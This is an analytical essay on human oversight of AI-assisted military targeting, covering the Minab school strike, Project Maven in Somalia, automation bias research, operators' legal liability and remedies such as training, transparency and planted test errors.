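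The civilian-protection teams might have helped. Michigan Public (2026) reports that they worked with commanders to make sure that targets were military, helped draw up no-strike lists that included schools, and advised on where civilians were concentrated. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut them by 90%. But the school seems to have stayed in the database as a military building even while the teams were larger, so we can't assume that a full staff would have found the error.

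### Whether to blame people or AI

Albergotti reported in Semafor in March that people, not AI, caused the Minab strike. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign, said that analysts had failed to recognise changes in the images or to add public information about the school to the database. He also noted that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this site had probably been on a list for years.

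In September, Bloomberg published a different account, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises that account, in which the causes included flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and "an overreliance on artificial intelligence". Erfan writes a partisan newsletter, and his headline goes further than the findings he describes, in which AI is one of several causes.

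The two accounts can both be true. People gave the building a military label before Maven existed, and nobody corrected it. Years later, staff may have relied on software for checks that had once taken human analysts hours. If the software did not flag the label and nobody looked further, that would be an omission error. It would also fit the argument in Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that AI can amplify intelligence failures it did not create.

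To show automation bias, however, the inquiry would need to establish what Maven displayed for this target, who saw it, and whether they trusted it over better evidence, and those details are not public. The clearest evidence so far suggests a different problem, since the databases produced a correct warning and people bypassed it. This was not algorithm aversion either, because CNN's sources describe the commanders as rushed, not as believing the warning was wrong.

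Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than analysts. A simple internet search could have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The argument is persuasive if somebody instructs the software to compare new images or search the internet. But software that only reads the target database would repeat the label "military", however capable it was.

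### What has changed since the strike

The inquiry's findings have been slow to reach the people who could use them. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version in April and that CENTCOM was still holding it in July. CENTCOM had also restricted access to the interviews with people involved in the strike, although commanders still attacking Iran might have learned from them. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections (DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

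The military normally assesses the results of a strike in three stages. Analysts completed the first two within a week, but as of early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years.

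The changes announced so far mostly add software. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon unveiled an initiative on AI agents. It also reports that some targeting experts hope automated checks against services such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for people to review. Such a check might well have flagged the Minab school. But these reports do not describe a rule that would block a strike until someone had dealt with the flag, and commanders at Minab were able to bypass the warnings they already had.

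Oversight of the software is also thin. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). By February 2026, the month of the strike, the Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

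### Maven in Somalia

A single strike cannot show whether decision-support systems make civilian deaths more or less likely overall. Airwars, which records civilian harm, looked for evidence in Somalia, where the US military introduced an early version of Maven in December 2017. That version used computer vision to find objects in drone video. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives figures for alleged US strikes.

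| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect the higher number of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but chance alone could easily produce a rise of that size, given that roughly nine strikes harmed civilians before Maven and 31 or more did afterwards.

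The timing makes it hard to blame Maven. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump removed a rule for parts of Somalia that had required near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. The "before" period therefore combines about 15 months under the old rule with nine under the new one. The administration also let more junior commanders approve strikes. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the previous year's total, so the campaign was already growing when Maven arrived.

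Maven may still have contributed to the rise in strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks. A better comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and similar strikes in the same months that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Researchers could also compare Somalia with a country where US forces followed the same looser rules without Maven.

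The counts are also uncertain. Hiiraan Online warns that Airwars' broad criteria help it capture covert American attacks but may also lead it to attribute other forces' strikes to the United States.

*Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) analysis for Airwars, found no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm. This is a fair answer to those who claim it did, including Palantir, which says Maven is critical to protecting civilians in war. But the figures don't rule out a benefit, because total deaths would still have risen if Maven had prevented some while looser rules caused many more.

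Maven's role is clearer in another case Shabibi describes. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

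If Barakat's account is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and missing it would have saved two lives.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after US intelligence indicated that it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo and had misidentified the cargo, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Officials discovered the mistake shortly before the planned operation. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to a CNN report of 18 September, which cited four anonymous sources.

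The case resembles Minab in that a false description entered an intelligence report and forces prepared to act on it, although the chatbot was not choosing a target for a weapon. People later in the process had to go back to the evidence about the cargo to find the error, because they could not have seen it by looking at the ship. A reviewer at Minab likewise could not have seen the error there in the words "naval base".

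Officials probably had more reason to recheck the Chinese ship than the Minab site. Boarding the ship could have caused a crisis with a nuclear power, whereas the Minab site was one low-priority target among about 1,000 on the first day of a war. The ship was also a single case, so rechecking it did not delay hundreds of others.

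## Whether an operator who has doubts will act on them

At Kunduz, a crew member warned that the gunship might be aiming at the wrong building, and the crew fired anyway. At Minab, commanders bypassed warnings that their target data were old.

### What an override costs the operator

Suppose an operator halts an engagement and the track turns out to be a missile, which hits a barracks. The log records who pressed the button and when. If the operator instead lets the machine fire at what turns out to be an airliner, the log records that the system labelled the aircraft hostile and the operator followed procedure. That operator can blame the machine, the people who approved it and the commander who switched it on.

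An operator who wanted only to avoid blame would override when

probability that the attack is wrongful > B ÷ (B + F)

where B is the blame for blocking a sound attack and F is the blame for following the machine into a wrongful one. With illustrative figures, an operator who expects three times as much blame for blocking a sound attack will act only when at least 75% sure that the attack is wrongful (3 ÷ 4). If only one wrongful attack in four ever comes to light, the threshold rises to 92% (3 ÷ 3.25). But a force that considers a wrongful attack 20 times as bad as a blocked sound one would want the operator to act at about 5% (1 ÷ 21). An operator who thinks the chances are even should therefore stop the attack by the force's standard, but would let it continue out of self-protection.

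People in other professions follow software to protect themselves. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers. Many did not think risk-assessment software predicted behaviour particularly well, but they preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that guides prescribing, may gain a reputation as "overprescribers" and even lose their licences. These examples show that such pressure exists, but not how strong it is in a weapon crew.

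Military rank probably adds to an operator's reluctance to contradict a weapon. Coco suggests that both the hierarchy and the money spent on developing the weapon may have this effect. A junior operator who rejects the system's output may also seem to be rejecting the judgement of the officers who chose it. Raising a doubt also takes time, which a superior may want for the next target.

Colleagues may also lose patience with an operator who overrides the machine. In the earlier example, where the machine was right 99% of the time, about seven in eight overrides were mistaken. A crew that has watched someone wrongly halt seven engagements may not welcome an eighth interruption, even though it could be right.

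Blame can also make operators too cautious. After a much-publicised friendly-fire accident, an operator may fear firing more than holding fire. Commanders influence this balance through what they investigate and whom they punish.

### Seeing the evidence and deferring anyway

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. An operator might approve the label "military truck" without looking at the video. In the strong form, the person has seen the contradictory evidence and follows the machine anyway. An operator might see a red cross on the roof and still approve the label because the software is usually right.

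Automation bias requires that the evidence be accessible in practice. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore do not count the reported 20-second approvals of Lavender's targets as automation bias, to the extent that the officers had no reasonable chance to check them. They call such approvals wrongful use or misuse of the system.

An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples, has been interpreted as showing strong automation bias. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment. This improved 29 estimates and spoiled 38 that had been correct. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it made them larger. Chance could explain the difference between 38 and 29, so the experiment is weak evidence that deferring to the AI made the experts less accurate.

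A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues provides more persuasive evidence. Participants judged from a stranger's record whether that person would cooperate with them, and chose whether to cooperate themselves. Of those who thought the stranger very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, but 44% did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

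Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak automation bias as negligence, but think the strong form damages moral agency. The operator is there to weigh the reasons for and against a particular attack. An operator who says "I saw signs that it was an ambulance, but the system is usually right" has relied on the system's usual accuracy instead of weighing the evidence about the target. They consider this even more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous weapon, because the operator was there to exercise judgement and gave it up.

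They also argue that the strong form can undermine a person's autonomy. An operator who is confident that an attack is wrong but carries it out because a machine disagrees acts against their own beliefs. They accept that this argument does not cover an unsure operator, who may have good reason to trust the machine more. Even then, they would question the operator's autonomy if the machine kept making mistakes and the operator's trust never changed.

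Deferring to a machine with a good record can be sensible if the operator has no better information. The argument against deferring is much stronger when the operator has information that the machine lacks. If the software cannot recognise protective emblems, its good record with ordinary trucks is little evidence of how it will handle a truck with a red cross on it.

### Orders and machine recommendations

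Soldiers must obey lawful orders and can face punishment if they refuse, but they must not carry out a manifestly unlawful order. The best-known description of such an order comes from an Israeli case about killings in the Arab village of Kafr Qasim. On 29 October 1956, Israeli border police imposed a curfew there, with orders to shoot anyone found outside. They killed nearly 50 villagers who were coming home from work and did not know about the curfew. Officers in some neighbouring villages had the same orders but held their fire.

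In 1958 a military court convicted eight men, ruling that a soldier cannot use a manifestly unlawful order as an excuse because its illegality flies above it "like a black flag". All eight were free within two years, and another court fined the brigade commander who had imposed the curfew a single small coin.

Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, contains a similar rule. A person who commits a war crime under orders can use those orders as a defence only if they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

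| The order | If the operator obeys | If the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No liability | Possible punishment for disobedience |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | A possible defence | No offence, but the operator may have to convince a court |
| Manifestly unlawful | Liability | The operator has done what the law requires |

An operator who has doubts does not know which row applies. In the first two rows, obeying is usually safer for the operator.

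A machine's recommendation is not an order under Article 33, which refers to orders from a government or a superior, so rejecting a recommended target is not in itself disobedience. Gaeta argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that the user of an autonomous weapon performs the criminal act, so the operator cannot treat the weapon as the attacker.

A commander can affect whether operators act on their doubts by ordering them to engage every track that the system labels as a missile. Such an order may be lawful, especially during a ballistic missile attack. But if the system labels an airliner as a missile, the order does not excuse an operator who knows what the aircraft is and fires anyway. An operator who only suspects a mistake has to weigh that suspicion against a clear order.

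The black-flag test does not help that operator much. At Kafr Qasim, soldiers could see what was wrong with the order from its wording, but an operator cannot tell from the word "missile" on a screen whether the label is correct.

Some doubts concern attacks that the law permits but does not require, as with the girl on the Afghan mountaintop. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, cite George Orwell's account of the Spanish Civil War, in which he chose not to shoot an enemy soldier running along a trench holding up his trousers. They see this freedom to hold fire as a reason to keep people in control, even if autonomous weapons would obey the law more strictly. They accept that this reason might not be enough if an autonomous weapon greatly reduced suffering.

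An operator is free to act on doubts only if the commander allows it, since refusing a superior's order to carry out a lawful attack may be a military offence.

### When failing to stop an attack could be a crime

Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead hits a bus full of civilians after its operator fails to intervene. The treaties describe unlawful attacks as acts, such as launching an attack, but most national legal systems treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from such failures. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a general clause on omissions, and scholars disagree about whether the Statute covers them.

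The duty to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack could be the duty required for criminal liability for an omission, although breaching it is not itself a crime under either treaty. The operator must also have been able to act, so if a force removed the stop button, the operator would no longer be liable for failing to stop the attack. Bo's later article, *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for a new treaty obligation to ensure human control, partly to prevent this loss of accountability.

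A court would then have to consider the operator's state of mind. The table draws on Bo and Coco, and applies if the court treats a failure to stop the attack as equivalent to an act.

| Operator's state of mind | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted the weapon to hit civilians | Liable | Liable |
| Was practically certain that it would | Liable | Liable |
| Saw the risk and let the attack continue | Liable on the broader reading that an international tribunal has followed | Probably not liable, though lawyers disagree |
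| Never noticed the risk | Not liable | Not liable |

These rules can penalise operators for investigating. An operator who looks into a strange track and begins to suspect an error moves from the bottom row to the one above, while a colleague who never looks stays at the bottom. Coco explains that under the Rome Statute an honest mistake about the target rules out liability, even if it was unreasonable. The operator's commander may also avoid liability, because a commander's responsibility normally depends on a crime by a subordinate.

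Coco suggests that lawmakers consider offences based on negligence, or even offences that require no guilty state of mind, perhaps with lighter sentences. A negligence offence would reduce the legal advantage of not looking for errors. Coco also cites early studies in which accountability reduced automation bias, though other researchers question this. If the law punished operators only for missing errors, they could protect themselves by stopping more engagements, including sound ones.

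Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, sees no special accountability gap here, because a soldier who kills a civilian by honest mistake is not a war criminal either. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies to this argument. The comparison works well for a single accident, but the same software fault can recur in every weapon that uses the software, and many operators could honestly miss it without any of them being liable.

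### The moral crumple zone

The person nearest the machine may still get the blame, even if they had limited control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, and the operators wrongly concluded there was too much water. They shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored persistent faults in the plant's filters and designers had given the operators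 a misleading display.

Three Mile Island, an example of the moral crumple zone, fits the idea that a mistaken override attracts more blame. The operators had overridden an automatic system that was right, and a journalist later said that the plant would have saved itself if they had left it alone. Their case therefore doesn't contradict the idea that operators can avoid blame by deferring to a machine, as the moral crumple zone seems to.

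In another of Elish's cases, however, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, faced possible manslaughter charges. So an operator can also be blamed for doing nothing, at least when intervening is their whole job.

Elish's idea draws attention to other people's share of the blame but does not settle how large each share should be. The operators at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse, as Elish accepts, and the presidential commission that investigated it concluded that it would have been minor without human failures. The idea could also excuse operators too readily. An operator who had a clear picture of the situation, enough time and a working stop button deserves more blame than one who had none of these.

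The military accidents described earlier only partly support this idea. The Army board recommended a reprimand for the director involved in the loss of the F/A-18. But the British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its rules, and the Pentagon cleared the crew of the Vincennes.

### Experiments on moral decisions

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), a Dutch study, examined how responsible people feel when they share moral decisions with software. The researchers asked seven health professionals to assign simulated pandemic patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home treatment, with too few beds for everyone. The software gave advice, divided the patients between itself and the professional, or made every decision according to values the professional had stated beforehand.

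When the software's advice differed from their own opinion, many of the professionals doubted themselves more than the software and took the difference as a sign to change their decision. They thought the advice represented what doctors generally decide, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact, it came from ten people without medical expertise, who had assessed the patients as if beds were unlimited.

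They also felt responsible only for their own decisions, although the researchers had told them they were responsible for the software's behaviour too. When the software made every decision and they could not intervene, all seven felt uncomfortable, and four felt little motivation to supervise it. Seven people are too few to show how common these reactions are.

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version in which 21 people, who were not required to have medical training, played the doctor. Participants reported the least moral burden when the software decided alone, but their sense of control did not differ significantly between the arrangements. How much control a supervisor feels may therefore be a poor guide to how much they have.

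Across all the arrangements, 54% of decisions followed the ethical guidelines. The share was highest when people and software divided the patients, and lowest when people worked alone. More human involvement therefore did not always make decisions more ethical, at least by the guidelines' definition.

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* describes a simulated firefighting task with 72 participants. When the software was less autonomous, participants had more moral trust in it and human control was greater. Trust and a sense of responsibility may make people more willing to step in, but neither triage experiment tested whether participants would stop a harmful decision the software had already begun to carry out.

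### Stanislav Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computer reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. His job was to report to his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He could not have launched a counterattack himself.

He doubted the warning because the system was new, radar operators had seen no missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. Still, he later put the odds that the warning was real at about 50-50. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

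Petrov was right, but he was reprimanded for not keeping his log up to date during the alarm. He later noted that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and thought his colleagues might have reported an attack. His case shows that a person can contradict a machine under extreme pressure and face some personal consequences.

Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 to report a missile warning as a false alarm is weak evidence of how often people act on their doubts. Even if officers in his position rejected only one false alarm in 20, one of them would eventually become famous for it. Petrov's task was also easier in one respect than that of an operator on the loop, who has to interrupt an attack that will otherwise continue. Nor can we tell whether he showed good judgement or would have disbelieved any warning, because we do not know what he would have done if the missiles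 had been real.

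## What improves detection, and how to test a crew

To measure how well a crew tells wrongful decisions from sound ones, a force has to give it many of both and count how many of each it stops. A single case, such as the false alarm Petrov handled, is not enough. The same test shows whether a remedy works. If operators stop more wrongful attacks but also more sound ones, the remedy may only have made them more willing to object.

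### Practising with a machine that fails

Letting trainees see a machine fail can be much more effective than telling them that it might. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. A computer aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, half of them also experienced two faults that the aid did not report.

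In the test that followed, the aid reported the first nine faults correctly but did not report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. The second group had also checked more often while everything seemed normal, making about 19 requests for information a minute, compared with 14 in the first group.

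Practice with silent failures made students more watchful when no alarm sounded, but no more critical of the aid's advice. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, and the two groups did about equally badly. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, trainees who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more when the aid showed no fault. An air-defence crew would therefore need practice with both threats the system misses and friendly aircraft it labels as missiles.

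Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Bahner and colleagues found only that training reduced one kind of error, which is compatible with that conclusion. They analysed only 23 students and tested them on the day of the training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

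The main drawbacks of training with simulated failures are the simulator time it takes and the risk that crews learn to distrust a good system. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that experiencing failures affects operators more than experiencing reliable performance. A trainer who runs ten failures in one afternoon should therefore tell the crew how rare such failures are in service.

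### Judging before seeing the advice

People tend to start from the first figure or opinion they see and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. An operator who sees the label "command post" before studying the building may look for reasons to agree with it. Asking for the operator's own judgement before showing the label is meant to prevent this.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with people who judged defendants' guilt from witness statements. Wrong AI advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly if they saw it before giving their own. The researchers modelled the usual order, in which the advice comes first, on RisCanvi, software that rates Catalan prisoners' risk of reoffending. Officials see its rating, then confirm or change it. They reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the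 time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

The drawback is that people who commit to an answer first may also reject good advice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their answers afterwards. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so this reluctance meant they missed chances to correct their mistakes. Answering first took no longer, though, which matters for a busy targeting team.

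*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off. Judging first reduces reliance on wrong advice, but experts who do so make less use of advice better than their own judgement. The method can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three measures meant to make people think before accepting AI advice did not reduce bias. In the simulated drone strikes described earlier, people gave their own answers first but still deferred to the AI in most disagreements.

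Judging before seeing the system's output should therefore help most when operators have good evidence of their own. Before a planned strike, an analyst could record what a building is used for and how recent the evidence is, and only then see the software's label. An air-defence crew with a minute to decide has little time for this.

### Warnings about error

A warning takes almost no effort to give, but its effect is unreliable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people without medical expertise classified pictures of tissue from patients with an invented disease. A fictitious AI advised them on 60 pictures and was always wrong about the ten pictures of one type. The table shows how often people misclassified those ten.

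| Experiment | What the warning told people | Errors with the warning | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 29% |
| 1 | 80% of the advice is correct | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | About 17% | About 30% |
| 3 | The same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stressing an AI's risk of error more than its accuracy. The first experiment's results fit that recommendation, but chance could explain the difference between 13% and 20%. The third experiment repeated the second with the same warning, which this time made hardly any difference while people were receiving advice. A third group in that experiment, who classified the pictures without any AI, got only 4% of the same type wrong.

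People in the first experiment who received no warning estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. They still followed its mistakes more than any other group did. Operators can't work out which decisions to doubt from an overall error rate. A warning about a specific known weakness, such as Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, could be more useful.

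Warnings that people can dismiss may achieve little. In a study of automation bias for CSET, Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 and updated their software with more prominent alerts to keep drivers attentive. But drivers could ignore the instructions and some of the new safety features. By April 2024 the American road-safety regulator had opened another investigation, which covered the update.

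### Showing the machine's reasoning

Designers can also show operators what a system is doing, why, and what outcome it predicts. Researchers call this transparency. Several experiments have tested it with a person supervising unmanned vehicles, a task fairly similar to supervising weapons.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people defend a military base with air, ground and sea vehicles. For each of 24 missions, software proposed a preferred plan and an alternative. In eight missions participants saw only the basic plan, in eight they also saw the software's reasoning, and in eight they saw its predicted outcomes and uncertainty as well. The preferred plan was wrong 37% of the time. With more information, participants accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones, without a heavier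 workload or slower responses.

Later results on errors were less encouraging. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission, giving them up to 25 seconds per choice. Software recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with one that showed how the software had scored each vehicle. When the software was wrong, the fuller display contained a visible cue, such as a missing symbol for rain that should have counted against one vehicle.

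| Result per 100 missions | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 75 | 65 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 25 | 18 | 18 |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Students followed good advice more often and slightly faster with the fuller display, but they accepted about seven of every 25 wrong recommendations with either display. In a targeting cell, the same result would mean that operators approved more of the sound attacks and just as many wrongful ones.

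The difference between the two experiments may depend on how often the software was wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which transparency helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable system but not from a highly reliable one. People who expect a system to be right may not study its reasoning closely enough to find the mistake. If so, transparency helps least with the errors of a weapon that is nearly always right. But the experiments also used different displays, so the comparison is only suggestive.

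van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them on military tasks. The overall trend was positive, especially when people responded to proposals or supervised a system they could take over. But 12 of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task. In one that did use experts, licensed nuclear operators became worse at detecting faults in the plant when they had separate displays showing what the automation was doing. Time spent watching the machine may be time taken from watching the world.

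### Uncertainty, age and explanations

In Tatasciore's experiment, about half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. They rejected 74% of wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat" and only 64% of those labelled "highly". The labels made students more cautious about "somewhat" confident recommendations and less cautious about "highly" confident ones, but did not make the students more accurate overall.

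Pilots have shown a similar habit. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an aviation study by McGuirl and Sarter on decisions about ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from case to case were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on AI advice, includes displaying uncertainty in its list of measures with no effect on people's reliance. The same list includes two common forms of explanation, one that shows similar past examples and one that highlights the features behind a decision.

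Explanations can make a wrong answer look well founded. *AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. An operator can check "ambulance, red cross on roof" in a second by looking at the roof. "Matches the communication pattern of known fighters" might take an analyst hours to check, so a hurried operator must accept or reject it without checking.

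The source and date of the intelligence pass this test easily. An operator needs no expertise to see that a picture is ten years old. The argument for showing dates comes mainly from Minab, because the experiments here varied the system's reasoning and confidence but not the age of its data. Minab also suggests that showing the date is not enough if a commander can order everyone to ignore it.

### A second reviewer or an independent check

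A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two people make different mistakes. The operator in the earlier example stops 7 of 10 wrong decisions and blocks about 50 of 990 sound ones. If either this operator or an equally good colleague can halt an attack, and their mistakes are independent, together they will stop about 9 of the 10 wrong decisions and block about 97 sound ones.

A second reviewer adds less when some errors can't be detected from the information on the screen. Suppose two of the ten errors are undetectable and each reviewer catches seven of the other eight. The pair will then catch just under eight, less than one more than a single reviewer, but will still block nearly twice as many sound attacks.

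The evidence on whether a second reviewer helps is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists second opinions among the measures that help, but Skitka's two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone. A force could improve the chances of catching errors by hiding both the software's label and the first reviewer's decision from the second reviewer. It should also make the second review compulsory, at least for a random share of targets. In Fogliato's experiment, radiologists who had answered before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Having operators answer first can therefore make them less likely to seek a second opinion when it is optional.

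An automated check can be more independent than a colleague's check if it uses different data. One that reads the same outdated database as the targeting software would be quick but nearly useless. Software could compare every target's coordinates with a no-strike list, or compare the newest satellite image with the one used to label the target originally. At Kunduz, headquarters already had both the coordinates and the list. The extra work depends on the number of false alarms. If a check flags 100 of 1,000 targets and a person needs 30 minutes to resolve each flag, staff would spend 50 hours resolving them.

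### Pauses and caps

A mandatory pause keeps an operator from approving a target the moment it appears. Fogliato and colleagues mention earlier experiments with a "slow algorithm", which made people wait for the AI's advice while they considered the problem. Such measures reduced reliance on the AI and improved performance, but slowed decisions.

A cap on decisions per hour works similarly, and it also stops the operator from making up lost time by rushing through later cases. At 20 seconds a name, an officer could approve 180 names an hour. A cap of six an hour would allow ten minutes for each. The drawback is delay, which commanders in a hurry would notice immediately. Reviewing all 37,000 names on the reported Lavender list would take about 6,170 hours instead of 206, or about a month for 20 officers working ten hours a day.

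Extra time helps only if the operator has information to examine, so ten minutes with an undated label are hardly better than 20 seconds. A fixed pause is also impractical against an incoming missile, so an air-defence force would have to rely more on training and on better information about each track.

### How far the results apply to weapon crews

The machines in these experiments failed far more often than a force would accept from a weapon.

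| Experiment | Participants and task | How often the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Engineering students supervising a spacecraft | 3 of 14 faults |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | Adults judging guilt | 1 of 3 cases |
| Vicente and Matute | Students and online adults diagnosing an invented disease | 10 of 60 pictures |
| Mercado and colleagues | People choosing plans for unmanned vehicles | 37% of missions |
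| Tatasciore and colleagues | Students choosing unmanned vehicles | 25% of missions |

A remedy that helps operators catch mistakes when one recommendation in four is wrong may help much less when only one in 500 is wrong and operators have stopped looking.

Some medical studies have the advantage of using professionals. But an X-ray does not change while the radiologist looks at it, and nobody is trying to deceive the clinician, whereas a military target can move and the enemy may use decoys. Aviation is closer to military operations in its time pressure and reliance on crews. Pilots, though, often have separate instruments to check an alarm against, while a weapon operator may have only the sensor that misled the software.

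So a force can use these results to choose what to try, but it still has to measure the effect on its own crews.

### Planting errors among sound recommendations

The most direct test is to slip known errors into a crew's ordinary work and see how many it stops. Airports already test baggage screeners this way with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which images have been altered and reports anything suspicious as usual. A message then reveals that the threat was artificial, whether the screener caught it or missed it. Supervisors can compare detection rates between screeners and between types of weapon.

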